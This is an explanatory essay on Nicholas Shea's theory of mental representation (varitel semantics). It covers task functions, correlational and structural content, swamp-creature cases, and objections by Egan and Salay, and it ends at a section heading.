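# Nicholas Shea's "Representation in Cognitive Science": the theory, its critics and its use on neural networks

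## What problem does the book set out to solve, and what part do functions play?

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea tries to explain how states inside a brain or a machine come to be about things in the world. Cognitive scientists routinely rely on such states to explain behaviour. On the usual account, for example, a rat finds its way back to food because cells in its hippocampus (a brain region involved in navigation) represent where the rat is. But a firing cell is a physical event, and physics and biology offer no obvious model of how one physical event could be about a place across the room. Shea proposes a theory, which he calls varitel semantics, that explains this for a large class of cases.

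The *vehicle* is the physical state that does the representing, such as a pattern of neural firing. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, and it determines when the representation is correct. Shea calls the question of what determines a mental representation's content the "content question". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the thought that blossoms are forming. A theory of content should explain why the thought is about that, and not about the sun shining or pigs flying.

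The written word "cat" means cats because people who read it think of cats. The content of those thoughts cannot be explained in the same way, since each content would then be explained by another without end. Some representations must therefore have content that they do not borrow from anything else, and Shea wants to know where this underived content comes from. He looks for an account in non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative terms, which means it cannot rely on anything that already involves meaning, minds or what ought to be the case.

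Representations can also be wrong, and simple theories tend to have trouble explaining how. If the rat's cells fire in the pattern for the north corner while the rat sits in the south, it sets off the wrong way and misses the food. The error lies in the relation between the firing and a fact outside the animal. It makes no difference to how one neuron drives the next, yet it is supposed to explain why the rat went hungry. One simple theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. If dogs usually trigger a state and an odd-looking fox triggers it once, the state would then represent *dog or fox*, and the fox would count as a correct case. The same would apply to anything else that triggered the state, such as a shaggy sheep in poor light, so the state could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

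Most earlier philosophers began with beliefs, desires and conscious experience. Shea leaves these out and restricts his theory to what he calls *subpersonal* representations, whose content does not depend on consciousness, on justifying a person's beliefs, on the reasons people give one another, or on having the structure of a natural-language sentence. He does so partly because of the evidence available. The debate about beliefs relied on intuitions about what thoughts mean, and those intuitions conflicted. Nobody has trustworthy intuitions about what a neural signal means, but in some cases neuroscientists now understand both the computation behind a behaviour and much of the circuit that carries it out. In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea had already recommended asking what determines content in models of this kind, which predict well.

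Shea also excludes these features because they may help determine content. Consciousness might by itself fix the content of conscious states, and what a belief means may depend on shared norms for using words. Shea says he does not know whether his framework applies to these states. The exclusion is large, since most people think first of beliefs when they hear of mental content.

### Teleosemantics and the honeybee

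The closest ancestor of Shea's theory is *teleosemantics*, the family of theories on which content depends at least partly on functions. A function, in the biological sense used here, is what a trait is for, as the heart is for pumping blood. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of the approach, applies it to the honeybee's dance.

A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The direction of the dance varies with the direction of the nectar, and the time spent waggling varies with the distance. Other bees watch the dance and fly off accordingly to forage. The dancer is the *producer* of the signal and the watching bees are its *consumers*, and Millikan finds the signal's content by looking at what the consumers do. For example, two seconds of vertical waggling might send bees 400 metres towards the sun. Natural selection preserved that response to that dance because, often enough,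 there was nectar 400 metres away towards the sun, and that condition is the dance's content. Gravity also had to stay constant and the flight had to help the hive survive, but these conditions are the same for every dance, so they are not part of this one's content.

Teleosemantic theories can easily account for error. If a bee dances that way after the flowers have withered, the dance still has the content that there is nectar at that spot, so it is false. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts this as an advantage over rival naturalistic theories. He also says that teleosemantic theories are controversial because they imply that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts.

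Shea thinks the approach works fairly well for animal signals, but he doubts that it suits the brain. The consumer of a signal is easy to identify in a hive. It is harder to identify in a brain, where signals run forwards, backwards and sideways, and many of them together produce behaviour. One could treat each layer of processing as the consumer of the layer below, but its output is mostly more representations, and it is unclear how to say when those succeed without already knowing what they mean. Shea does not regard this argument as conclusive, but he would prefer a theory that needs no consumers.

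Learning raises a different problem, because the evolved function of a learning mechanism can be too general to determine what a new representation is about. Sometimes the function is specific enough. Infants plausibly have a mechanism for recognising individuals by their faces, so when a baby learns his father's face, the new representation inherits the function of tracking that man. But much learning is far more general. Someone who hears a loon's call a few times will come to recognise it, through a mechanism that evolved only to find patterns in its input. That function doesn't determine whether the new state is supposed to track loons, this loon or a certain pattern of sound. Shea draws on Fred Dretske, who tied content to learning by reward within a single life. In Dretske's account, an animal learns to reach right when a light comes on because the light indicated a peanut on the right.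 This covers only one kind of learning, and Shea wants a broader account.

Teleosemantics also faces the case of Swampman, an imaginary molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lightning happens to assemble in a swamp. He has no evolutionary history, so teleosemantics implies that he represents nothing, although he would walk and talk like anyone else. Shea gives little weight to the intuition that this is absurd, but he thinks the case raises a question that teleosemantics answers poorly: why should content depend on evolution, given the role content plays in explanations?

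### The test, and the rifle that fails it

When psychologists explain behaviour by representations, correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. For example, a man misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight. Shea wants a theory of content to make sense of this pattern by showing why recognising a system's representations gives us better explanations of its behaviour than we would otherwise have. He thinks it would be too strong to require that representations be indispensable. Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, treats showing what representations add to explanation as a separate challenge from determining their content. One can say what a state represents without saying what is gained by calling it a representation.

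The demand is hard to meet because Shea holds that vehicles are real physical things that act on one another, so a purely causal explanation is always available in principle. The surroundings affect the inputs, the inputs set off internal changes that end in movement, and the movement affects the surroundings. Shea calls this a "factorized" explanation. If it covers everything, content explains nothing further, and the philosopher Frances Egan does regard content as a gloss that theorists add.

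Shea borrows an example from the philosopher William Ramsey in which appealing to content would explain nothing extra. A finger moves a rifle's trigger, the trigger releases the firing pin, the pin ignites the charge, and the bullet flies out. The designers meant the pin to move when the finger does and to cause a shot. A teleosemantic theory that accepted functions from design could therefore treat the cartridge as a consumer and conclude that the moving pin represents *the trigger has been pressed; fire a bullet*. But each step of this supposed representational explanation matches a step of the mechanical one, so calling the pin a representation only relabels it.

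Content helps explain behaviour when different inputs and movements lead to the same outcome. Suppose an animal reaches the same food from many starting points, guided by different sights and using different movements. The episodes have little in common when described by their individual inputs and muscle movements, but they form one pattern when described by where the food is and where the animal gets to. Shea calls this "bridging", because a single relation to something distant covers many different immediate inputs. His definition of function ensures that bridging is present.

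### Task functions

The definition has two halves. The first concerns what a system can do now. An output F is a *robust outcome function* of a system S if and only if:

- (i) different kinds of input lead S to produce F; and
- (ii) S manages to produce F across a range of relevant external conditions.

"Output" covers movements, actions and their consequences. For clause (i), the inputs must differ in a way that matters to the mechanism. A detector that responds at both 20°C and 19.5°C has one kind of input, while one that responds to both warmth and light has two. Shea's example of a plant that closes its flowers at night fails the clause if the plant relies on temperature alone. If the plant is also sensitive to light, it meets the clause and may well have very simple representations. For clause (ii), the conditions must affect whether the attempt succeeds. When a squirrel raids a bird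 feeder, wind is relevant but the alignment of the planets is not. Shea does not require a system to have several ways of producing the outcome. A plant whose only method of getting a seedling into a gap in the forest is to scatter seed in every direction can still qualify if various cues about the season control when it does so.

The other half concerns the past. An output F is a *stabilized function* of S if and only if producing F has systematically had at least one of these effects:

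- (i) it contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce F;
- (ii) through learning, it contributed to S's disposition to produce F;
- (iii) where S is an organism, it contributed directly to S's own persistence.

"Systematically" excludes flukes. "Directly" picks out the step that produced the benefit. When a macaque moves its arm and gets a grape, the grape feeds it, not the arm movement. Clause (i) extends to traits that culture passes on. Clause (ii) covers learning from any kind of feedback, including money or a parent's smile, even if the reward has no biological value. For clause (iii), Shea's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which tumbles into a new direction when it meets a rising concentration of a harmful chemical. Tumbling has kept that individual bacterium alive, which is partly why it can tumble again. Dupre (2020), in *Representation in Cognitive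 Science by Nicholas Shea*, gives the example of earthworms, which churn the soil and so make it more suitable for themselves. The limit to organisms is deliberate, because without it a small rock that props up a larger one in a stream would have the function of doing so, since this keeps the small rock in place.

All three clauses concern the past. A definition based on what *would* help the organism would include almost any output, since almost any output would help in some circumstance. A future benefit also cannot explain why the animal acts now.

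Behaviour that satisfies one clause usually satisfies the others, as when a chickadee returns to food it has hidden, but there are exceptions. When a rat learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres, its behaviour satisfies only (ii). Some male spiders mate even though the female will then eat them, which satisfies (i) but not (iii).

Putting the halves together, F is a *task function* of S if and only if:

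- (a) F is a robust outcome function of S; and
- (b) either F is a stabilized function of S, or someone has intentionally designed S to produce F.

Reaching for a target shows both halves. In one experiment that Shea describes, researchers moved the target during a saccade, a quick eye movement during which people don't notice such changes. The subjects' hands still corrected course. This is robustness, which means producing the same outcome despite varied inputs and disturbances along the way. A slower mechanism keeps the fast one accurate. People who put on prism goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees at first miss by nearly that much. With repeated attempts they hit the target again, and when the goggles come off they miss in the opposite direction and have to readjust. Patients with damage to the cerebellum still correct a reach partway through but do not adapt to the goggles,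 so the two mechanisms are at least partly separate.

The first few reaches with the goggles on also show why Shea wants history in the definition. The arm goes quite reliably to the wrong place, and these reaches count as misses because earlier ones hit the target and brought rewards. If robustness were all that counted, we could say the person had acquired a new target, slightly to one side of the old one, and was hitting it every time.

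Shea ties robustness and stabilization together because they go together in nature, and not by coincidence. Selection favours backup routes to important outcomes, learning adds new routes, and staying alive preserves all of an animal's dispositions at once. A third feature tends to come with them: internal states that bear exploitable relations to the world, such as correlating with the things that matter for the task. If a system has all three features, we can infer a good deal more about it. On Sánchez's reading, stabilization helps to fix content, while robustness secures its explanatory role. This fits the case of the rifle, which passes clause (b), because its designers intended it to fire, but fails clause (a).

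The definition includes design because artefacts can robustly do things that no history has stabilized. An engineer could build a robot that finds a power source from any starting point and uses the energy to blow itself up. The robot has a task function, and could have representations that explain how it reaches the power source. But arriving counts as a success because the engineer intended it, and that intention is itself a mental state with content. Design therefore passes on content without explaining where it first came from, and Shea mostly sets it aside. An artefact that learns from feedback may also qualify under the learning clause, which is why the training of neural networks matters. Dupre describes design as supplying "the requisite normativity in lieu of stabilization". Shea would probably resist the word "normativity", since he regards both function and content as descriptive.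 People may judge a malfunction to be bad, but the theory doesn't include that judgement.

### The swamp macaque

Suppose lightning assembles a macaque that sees a grape, grasps it and eats it. A second bolt assembles another macaque, which reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of any grape it sees. Both have robust dispositions and a working brain. According to Shea, neither represents anything when it is created, because nothing yet makes one of them right and the other wrong.

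After some time, the first macaque has eaten, so its way of reaching has helped to keep it alive, and the rewards have reinforced it. Getting grapes is now a task function, the signals that guide its arm have content, and it is an error if an injury sends its hand off to one side. Reaching to the right of grapes has neither helped to keep the second macaque alive nor been reinforced by rewards.

Shea uses two more swamp creatures to argue that an animal doesn't succeed merely by doing what it robustly does. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, and Misser reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. Suppose that a small accident inside Catcher gives it Misser's dispositions, and it drops the next object. If robustness alone set the standard, Catcher would have succeeded at something new rather than failed. A swamp creature that robustly picked poisonous berries would likewise count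 as succeeding, even though the berries would kill it. Such a standard leaves no room for systematic error, and explaining error was a large part of the theory's purpose.

Shea contrasts this with standard teleosemantics, on which a creature without an evolutionary past would have no contents even after a long life of learning. The contrast is a little too sharp, because Millikan, as Shea acknowledges, allows some kinds of learning to create functions directly, and Dretske's theory never needed evolution. Shea was also not the first to seek a middle position. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argued that Swampman's states could become contentful while content still depended on the right kind of causal history. Shea does add survival as a source of functions, and he gives a different reason for requiring a history. Millikan's reason is that our generalisations about people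 hold of a historical kind, the human species, to which Swampman does not belong. Shea points out that Swampman would fall off a cliff exactly as we do, so some generalisations carry over, and Millikan still has to explain why those about content do not. David Papineau replies that swamp creatures do not exist, so our concepts need not cover them. Shea finds this reply incomplete too, unless history-based explanations are better than ahistorical ones for the creatures that do exist, and he thinks they are better because of the cluster.

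The newly formed swamp macaque's first reach is an uncomfortable case for Shea. The animal is hungry, it takes the grape, and the grape nourishes it. Shea has to hold that there was no success here for representations to explain, although a neuroscientist who treated its brain like any other macaque's would predict the reach correctly. He admits that his sense of there being no real success or failure yet is an intuition, so his case rests mainly on the cluster of properties, which supports a claim about which category is most useful to science. For that purpose, it matters little that the category excludes a creature nobody will ever meet. The cluster gives weaker support to the claim that the animal truly lacks something at noon that it has by evening, particularly as stabilization comes in degrees and content need not arrive at a precise moment.

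The restriction to subpersonal states also makes the theory's dependence on history easier to accept. Shea need not deny that a swamp *human* would have conscious thoughts from the start, because his theory does not cover them. If someone extended it to beliefs and kept the dependence on history, the old objection would be almost as strong as before. For the signals that steer an arm towards a grape, it seems reasonable to accept a short delay before they mean anything in return for an account of what it is for them to be wrong.

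## How do correlation and structure determine what a state represents?

A task function determines what counts as success for a system, but not what its internal states represent. For Shea, that depends on how those states relate to the world. The system can use some of these relations. For example, if a cell fires mostly when a rat is in the north corner, the rest of the rat's brain can use the cell's firing to produce behaviour suited to that corner. Shea calls such relations *exploitable* and examines two, correlation and structural correspondence.

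### Correlations that a system can use

Shea starts from a very weak notion. An item *a* in state F carries *correlational information* about an item *b* being in state G if and only if:

P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb)

*a*'s state carries information about *b*'s if *a*'s being in state F changes the probability that *b* is in state G. For example, forty-two rings in a tree trunk make it much more probable that the tree is 42 years old, so the rings carry information about its age.

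An animal can rely on a correlation only if it extends from past cases to new ones, and does so for a reason. Shea imagines a shade of green that, on meat, is a sign of harmful bacteria. Someone who falls ill after eating green meat starts to avoid leaves of the same shade, and these leaves happen to contain a toxin. The avoidance works, but only by luck, since the bacteria have nothing to do with the toxin. To exclude such cases, Shea defines *exploitable correlational information*. It exists when there are regions, one for *a* and one for *b*, within which *a*'s being in F does one of two things:

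- (i) it raises the probability that *b* is in G, for a single reason; or
- (ii) it lowers that probability, for a single reason.

A region is usually a stretch of space and time, but it can also be a set, such as the members of a species. A region can be small. Shea mentions, for example, facial expressions that might predict behaviour only among people in their twenties in one part of London in the early 2010s. The correlation need not be strong. A noise that seldom indicates a predator may still be worth fleeing from, because being eaten is so much worse than fleeing needlessly.

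This still leaves too many candidates for content. The firing of the rat's cell also correlates with activity in the rat's eyes, the smell of that corner and anything the experimenter has left there.

### A machine that finds its power source

To show which correlations matter, Shea describes a toy machine that moves along a line. The level of one internal component, *r*, rises with the machine's distance from the start of the line, and the level of another, *t*, sets a target. A third component computes the difference, δ = t − r. A fourth, *a*, converts δ into wheel velocity, so the machine moves until δ is zero. At first *t* changes at random, and the machine heads for one place after another. When it happens to stop at a power source, the recharge fixes *t* at its current value. After that the machine returns to the same spot from anywhere on the line, and reaching the power source has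 become a task function through learning.

Suppose the power source is 10 units along the line, so *t* stays at 10. The table shows the machine starting from position 2, first with a correct *r* and then with an *r* that is always 3 too high.

| Actual position | Correct *r* | δ | *r* 3 too high | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0 (stops) |
| 10 | 10 | 0 (stops) | not reached | not reached |

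With the correct reading, the machine stops at 10 and recharges. With the faulty one, it stops at 7, because *r* has already reached 10. If *r* represents the machine's position, the misreading explains the failure. The error also spreads to δ, which registers no remaining distance at position 7 when there are 3 units to go, even though the subtraction was correct. It does not affect *t*, which does not depend on *r*. Shea thinks this pattern supports treating representations as real parts of a system. If contents were only a convenient summary of behaviour, we would have no reason to expect an error in one component to spread to those that depend on it.

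So far the example assumes that *r* represents position. But suppose a lamp at the start of the line lights the bench, and the light fades with distance. Then *r* correlates with light intensity as well, and with the activity of the sensors that feed it. Shea chooses between these candidates with the central definition of his theory. A component's *UE information* ("unmediated explanatory information") is the exploitable correlational information that:

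- (i) helps to explain how the system performs its task functions, through its components implementing an algorithm; and
- (ii) does so without mediation, meaning that the explanation does not rely on a further correlation between the condition in question and some other condition.

Shea defines an algorithm as a series of operations on representations through which a system performs a function, where each operation corresponds to a real causal step inside the system. Explaining the system's performance can mean explaining how the outcome was stabilized, how the system produces it robustly, or both. On Shea's account, a component R represents a condition C if R carries unmediated explanatory (UE) information about C.

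Light intensity fails clause (ii). We can explain how the machine reaches the source by saying that *r* correlates with light intensity, but only if we add that the light varies with position. The same is true of the sensors. *a* correlates with how fast the wheels turn, but this matters only because turning wheels move the machine. The direct explanation is that *r* correlates with the machine's position, *t* with the location of the power source, δ with the distance between them and *a* with the machine's velocity.

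Shea also offers an evidential test, a fallible way of finding out what UE information a component carries. With everything else held fixed, we look for the correlation that would most improve performance if it were stronger and most damage it if it were weaker. For example, if a shadow makes the light at position 4 as dim as it normally is at position 8, an *r* that tracked light perfectly would read 8 there, and δ would be 2 when the true distance was 6. An *r* that tracked position perfectly would avoid this mistake, so strengthening the correlation with position helps more.

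The test provides evidence but isn't conclusive, because a backup mechanism might keep performance up even when an important correlation weakens. Shea also restricts the test to natural properties, because otherwise it would select an artificial condition such as *the machine is at position 4 and there is no noise anywhere in the system*. That condition would predict success very well but is a poor candidate for a causal explanation.

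Neuroscientists already use a method much like this, called model-based fMRI. They work out which algorithms could produce the choices people make in a task, such as picking whichever image is more likely to bring a reward. They then look for brain areas whose activity varies from trial to trial with the quantities each algorithm computes. Shea points out that they are in effect looking for correlations that explain how people perform the task. This parallel is good evidence that his theory fits the way scientists assign contents. It is weaker evidence for the historical part of the theory, because a scanner records only current brain activity.

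The theory relies heavily on explanation. Shea assumes that causal explanations track objective relations of dependence, and says that if they do not, every other science has the same problem. That seems fair when the question is whether one thing depends on another. But he also needs some explanations to be objectively better than others. For example, he rejects the claim that *r*, δ and *a* all register distance to the power source, some more noisily than others, because it ignores what the subtraction does and so explains less well how the machine works. He is surely right about this machine, but it is harder to show that such rankings never depend on what the person asking wants to know.

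### The frog

The frog's fly detector is a standard test case for theories of content. In the simplified version that philosophers use, the frog's retina has an array of cells, each of which triggers a tongue strike at a particular location. The frog cannot tell flies from other small dark moving things, so it also snaps at a pellet on a fine wire. When one of these cells fires, it is more likely that a certain pattern of light is on the retina, that a little black thing is at the corresponding location, and that a fly is there.

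Shea's theory implies that the cell represents the fly, even though the cell's strongest correlation may be with the pattern of light. A frog does not benefit from its prey being small and black. If we explain the detector's evolution by its correlation with little black things, we therefore have to add that such things were usually nutritious in the frog's surroundings. This makes the explanation mediated, and the same is true of an explanation by the pattern of light. The correlation with flies explains the detector's evolution without such an addition. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the cell misrepresents, although nothing in the frog has malfunctioned.

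A signal can therefore represent something that the animal cannot discriminate, or something that does not cause the signal. If the cell responded to patches of light on the ground where prey tended to land a moment later, it would still represent prey, because the theory requires only a correlation.

Different cells in the frog represent different locations. They all carry the information that a fly is nearby, but each triggers a strike at a particular location. The content *fly at this location* therefore explains more about how the frog catches flies than *fly nearby* does.

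### How much indeterminacy is acceptable?

These considerations do not always determine a single content. The toy system's *t* correlates with the location of a power source and with the location of something worth reaching, and the two correlate equally well and explain the machine's success equally directly. Shea accepts that there is no fact about which one *t* represents. He accepts something similar for the frog, whose cells represent something between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*.

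Shea argues that this much indeterminacy is appropriate for such simple systems. For this machine, every place worth reaching is a charging point, and nothing inside it responds differently to the two. The distinction comes from our language, which is more precise than anything in the machine. Shea leaves open whether *t* has both contents or has one that our words capture only roughly. More complex systems should have more determinate contents, because their components do more specialised jobs and the contents have to fit together. Even in the toy system, if *t* represents the location of a power source, δ has to represent the distance to a power source and not to something worth reaching.

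The argument is convincing as long as the two conditions coincide. If someone replaced the charger with a repair station, *t* would be wrong on one reading and right on the other, and the theory would not determine which reading is correct. This matters little for explaining what the machine has done so far, but it limits how far the theory can be used to identify errors in new surroundings. Critics have raised other cases that are harder for the theory to handle.

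### Structural correspondence

On a map, the distances between points match the distances between towns. This is a match between relations, and Shea defines it generally. There is a *structural correspondence* between a relation V on some vehicles and a relation H on some things in the world if and only if there is a function *f* that maps the vehicles onto the things, such that for any two vehicles v₁ and v₂:

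V(v₁, v₂) ↔ H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

So V holds between two vehicles exactly when H holds between the things they map to. Two vehicles may map to the same thing.

This condition is trivial by itself. If four coffee mugs are paired arbitrarily with four macaques ranked by dominance, we can say that one mug "tops" another whenever its macaque outranks the other's. The mugs then mirror the hierarchy, and they would do so under any other pairing, with "tops" redefined to suit. But nobody could use the mugs to find out which macaque is dominant without already knowing. In the same way, Shea notes, the pebbles on a London parade ground already corresponded to the towns and rivers of India before the colonial Survey of India began. The Survey's achievement was to produce maps on which distances that people could easily see matched distances that mattered to the colonial government.

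A structural correspondence is *exploitable*, on Shea's definition, if it meets two restrictions:

- (i) processing in the system is systematically sensitive to the relation V among the vehicles; and
- (ii) the relation H, and the things it relates, matter to the system, given its task functions.

The relation V must also exist independently of how later processing reacts to each vehicle. Otherwise a look-up table, which stores a response for each symbol, would qualify, because one can always define a relation among the symbols from similarities among the responses.

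An exploitable correspondence becomes a *UE (unmediated explanatory) structural correspondence* when it plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. It then determines content. When the relation V holds between two vehicles, this represents that the relation H holds between the things they correspond to.

### Place cells and alarm calls

Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, which contains *place cells*, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular location. These correlations alone do not make a map, because they do not relate the cells to one another. The cells' positions in the brain do not match the layout of the places either. But as the rat explores, cells for neighbouring places come to activate one another. When the rat is resting or about to set off, the cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes. Shea supposes that the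 rat chooses a short route by choosing a short sequence.

If so, the correspondence meets both restrictions. Processing is sensitive to which cells activate which, and closeness between places matters to an animal on its way to food. So when one cell activates the next, this represents that the two places are near each other. Correlation still determines which place each cell represents, though a new cell could come to represent a place purely through its links to other cells, before it had ever fired there.

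The evidence for the supposition about route choice is mixed. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, studied theta sweeps, sequences in which place cells fire in quick succession during each cycle of a brain rhythm of 6 to 12 cycles per second. Five rats crossed a maze of platforms on which the way forward often led away from the goal. The sweeps pointed mainly towards the remembered goal, whichever way the rat was moving or facing, and did so more strongly before correct choices than before mistakes. These findings support a role for the sweeps in planning. However, Yu and colleagues found no significant correlation between a sweep's direction and the direction in which the rat moved next. The sweeps seem to indicate where the goal is, which is different from comparing the lengths of routes.

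The sequences that occur during rest are closer to Shea's example. *The hippocampus as a generative model*, a review by Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026), reports conflicting results about them. In some experiments the sequences predicted the rat's next path. In another they were unrelated to the next choice and instead ran through previously rewarded places and places the rat had not visited recently. Nalluru and colleagues suggest that such sequences may train the brain's model of its surroundings and protect old memories, without determining the next move. Shea's definitions do not depend on how this conflict is resolved, and a correspondence used in training could still contribute to a task function. But his account of how this correspondence gets its content, through the choice of short routes, depends on a hypothesis that neuroscientists have not settled.

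The alarm calls of vervet monkeys provide an example of a correspondence that a system does not use. Vervets have one call for eagles, one for leopards and one for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define an ordering of the calls that mirrors the ordering of the predators by height. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to that call alone, without comparing it with the other two, and the response is useful because the call correlates with eagles. Since the monkeys do not use the ordering of the calls, it represents nothing.

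The honeybee's dance falls between these cases. Similar dances have similar contents, but in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure* (2023), Shea argues that the dance is not a kind of map, because the watching bees never respond to the relation between two dances. He calls the dance an "organized" system and the vervets' calls a "nominal" one. Because the dance is organized, a single mechanism can handle every distance, including one that no bee has signalled before. But on Shea's account the content of each dance still comes from correlation.

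Shea argues that structural correspondence can exist without correlation, so it is not just a complicated kind of correlation. The two do occur together in place cells, where links between cells make it more probable that the corresponding places are close. But suppose a group of neurons happens to run through a repeating cycle of ten stages, and a plant's life cycle also has ten. The neural cycle carries no information about the plant, because it would be the same whatever the plant did, but an animal could learn to use it to work out how long the plant takes to get from one stage to another. The example is invented, but it shows that correlation would not cover every possible case.

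### Eight conditions and no master definition

Shea's theory has two exploitable relations and four sources of task functions: natural selection, learning from feedback, an organism's own persistence, and deliberate design. Each source can combine with either relation, giving eight conditions, each sufficient for content. In 2007 Shea had combined correlational information with functions in an account he called *infotel semantics*, which he applied to simple cases such as animal signals. The name *varitel* reflects the newer theory's wider scope, since both the relations and the functions now vary.

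Shea does not look for a single definition behind the eight conditions. Any definition broad enough to cover them all might also cover many other things, and if almost everything had content, content would no longer explain much. He also allows that other exploitable relations may be found. This makes the theory hard to refute with a single counterexample, because a representation that meets none of the eight conditions might only show that a ninth is needed. It also makes the theory better at showing that a state has content than at showing that a state lacks it.

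## What have critics objected, and how has Shea replied?

*Mind & Language* (2020) and *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science* (2021) published commentaries on the book with Shea's replies. Frances Egan raises the most threatening objection. She thinks content is a convenient way for theorists to talk. If she is right, Shea has not explained content without relying on minds.

### Do theorists' preferences decide what the frog represents?

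In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) returns to the frog. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all make its cell fire, and Egan accepts that each of these dependences is real. It is no accident that the three conditions go together in the frog's usual surroundings, so she thinks the frog relies equally on all three correlations.

To get a single content, Shea has to prefer one correlation, and he chooses the one that gives an unmediated explanation of the frog's success, meaning one that needs no further correlation. But on Egan's analysis, an explanation is unmediated when it is given in terms of the same property that the theorist used to describe the task. If the task is getting nutrients, an explanation in terms of nutritious objects needs no extra step, while one in terms of dark things does. The first is simpler and easier to follow, and Shea writes that without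 the extra fact it would be "opaque" how the correlation with dark things helped frogs. Egan concludes that a naturalistic theory cannot let this preference settle what a cell represents, because how easy an explanation is to follow matters only to people who want explanations.

In the book, Shea relies on the objectivity of causal explanation. He argues that our interests may affect whether we explain behaviour by content, but not what the content is. This does not answer Egan, who agrees that the correlations are objective but objects that there are too many of them.

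In his later reply, Shea says that the relevant question is what stabilized the behaviour, whereas Egan's three statements are about what makes the cell fire. He imagines a rat that sees food from location L in a maze and takes an efficient route to it. The firing of one of its place cells correlates with the rat's being at L, with a black dot on the floor there, and with an arrangement of visible features. Setting off in that direction led to food because the rat was at L. The dot and the visible features did not help the rat reach food, just as the blackness of a frog's prey does not help feed the frog. Similarly, the volume of everyday objects correlates with their mass, but only mass tips the scales. An explanation that names the real cause may be easier to follow, but on Shea's view that is not why the cause determines content.

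This answers Egan for states that lead straight to behaviour. What fed the frog is an ordinary causal question that an experimenter could investigate with pale flies and dark pellets. But Shea says most cases in cognitive science are more complex. In one of his examples, the brain combines states that register the colour of a surface with states that register local motion. The resulting state correlates with the direction in which a whole object is moving. Only the object's direction explains the reward, while the colours and local motions explain why the final state correlates with that direction. To find the contents of the earlier states, Shea looks for outside conditions that together make the object's direction likely, in a way that parallels how the earlier states together produce the final one.

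Patterns of light on the retina seem to meet this requirement too. Shea could exclude them because they indicate the object's motion only through their connection with surfaces. But he would then be excluding one correlation because it depends on another, and no reward is attached to this step that would show which condition mattered. Egan's objection is more persuasive here than for the frog.

Egan cites the philosopher Karen Neander's work on toads, which have brain cells that respond to moving wormlike shapes whether or not they are edible. Neander takes the content to be *moving wormlike stimulus*, whereas Delić (2019), in *Nicholas Shea, Representation in Cognitive Science*, places Shea among those who tie content to successful behaviour and not to what the animal can discriminate. However, Shea concedes that an early visual signal in a real animal usually serves several purposes, which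 would make its content closer to *little black thing*. He and Neander may therefore disagree less about real frogs and toads than the standard example suggests.

### Could we explain behaviour without content?

In a second argument, Egan accepts Shea's point that an account limited to immediate inputs and movements would miss larger patterns in behaviour. But Egan argues that we can state such a pattern by saying that one internal state correlates with a distant condition and another leads to a distant outcome. For Egan, saying that the first state *represents* the condition is useful shorthand. The internal states are real and essential to the explanation, but their content is a gloss. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan adds that the relation between neural activity and a stimulus is part of the scientific theory itself, and that this relation helps to determine content but is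 not content.

In the book, Shea considers two ways a critic might avoid appealing to representation. The critic might explain each behaviour by citing correlation, correspondence, robustness and history separately. Shea thinks such explanations would be too complicated and would miss the fact that these features regularly occur together. Or the critic might accept the whole cluster of features but refuse to call it representation. Shea thinks that dispute is about a label. Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal, arguing that the cluster explains success and failure without any mention of content. Shea replies that robust correlations are only part of the cluster, and that they can explain how an animal reliably produces an outcome but not why some reliable outcomes count as successes.

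Shea is right that correlations alone are not enough. But Egan could add the history of stabilization to her explanation, since it is no more semantic than the correlations are. The two would then agree on all the facts that explain behaviour and disagree only about whether content consists in those facts or is a way of talking about them. Shea can reply that discovering what content consists in does not show that it is a gloss, just as discovering what water is made of did not show that water is one. But on this defence, content explains no more than the cluster of features it consists in. Its advantage is that it picks out in one step several features that tend to occur together.

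Daniel Calder and Jonny Lee, in their review of the book, also doubt that the theory establishes realism about representation. Shea argues that because content has explanatory value, the states that carry it are real. Calder and Lee think this kind of inference needs its own defence, which they also find missing in much of the field. Shea is more cautious about causation, claiming that content is at least explanatory but staying neutral on whether it is also a cause. Using an example from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, he compares content to the squareness of a peg, which explains why the peg won't fit a round hole even if other properties of the wood are the cause.

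Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, rejects any search for content inside the head. She uses Aristotle's distinction between an efficient cause, which sets something off, and a final cause, which is the thing's purpose. Suppose some of an animal's neurons fire when it smells a pheromone. The activity in its nose is the efficient cause of the firing, and keeping track of potential mates is the final cause. The two descriptions complement each other, so Salay thinks it is confused to call either the better explanation.

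Salay argues that realism about content requires final causes to act as efficient causes, and that robustness cannot show that they do. Someone who gets up for a piece of cake and forgets about it when the phone rings still meant to get the cake, so pursuing a goal doesn't require robustness. Robustness isn't sufficient either. One image classifier may tolerate kinds of noise that make another fail simply because it was trained on different examples, which is a poor reason to say that only the first pursues a goal. Salay adds that neurons are parts of an animal's behaviour rather than causes of it, just as the movement of the lungs is part of breathing.

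Much of this criticism does not apply to Shea's theory. He does not claim that content is an efficient cause, he leaves out conscious intentions such as wanting cake, and he never relies on robustness alone. One part of a process can also cause a later part, as when a signal in the visual cortex leads to an arm movement. Salay is more convincing when she objects that Shea compares representational explanations with chains of local causes, which miss large-scale patterns almost by definition. Dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system and its surroundings change together over time, can capture such patterns without representations. The book hardly discusses this theory, so Shea has shown only that explanations using content improve on those that trace local causes.

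### Does cognitive science explain success?

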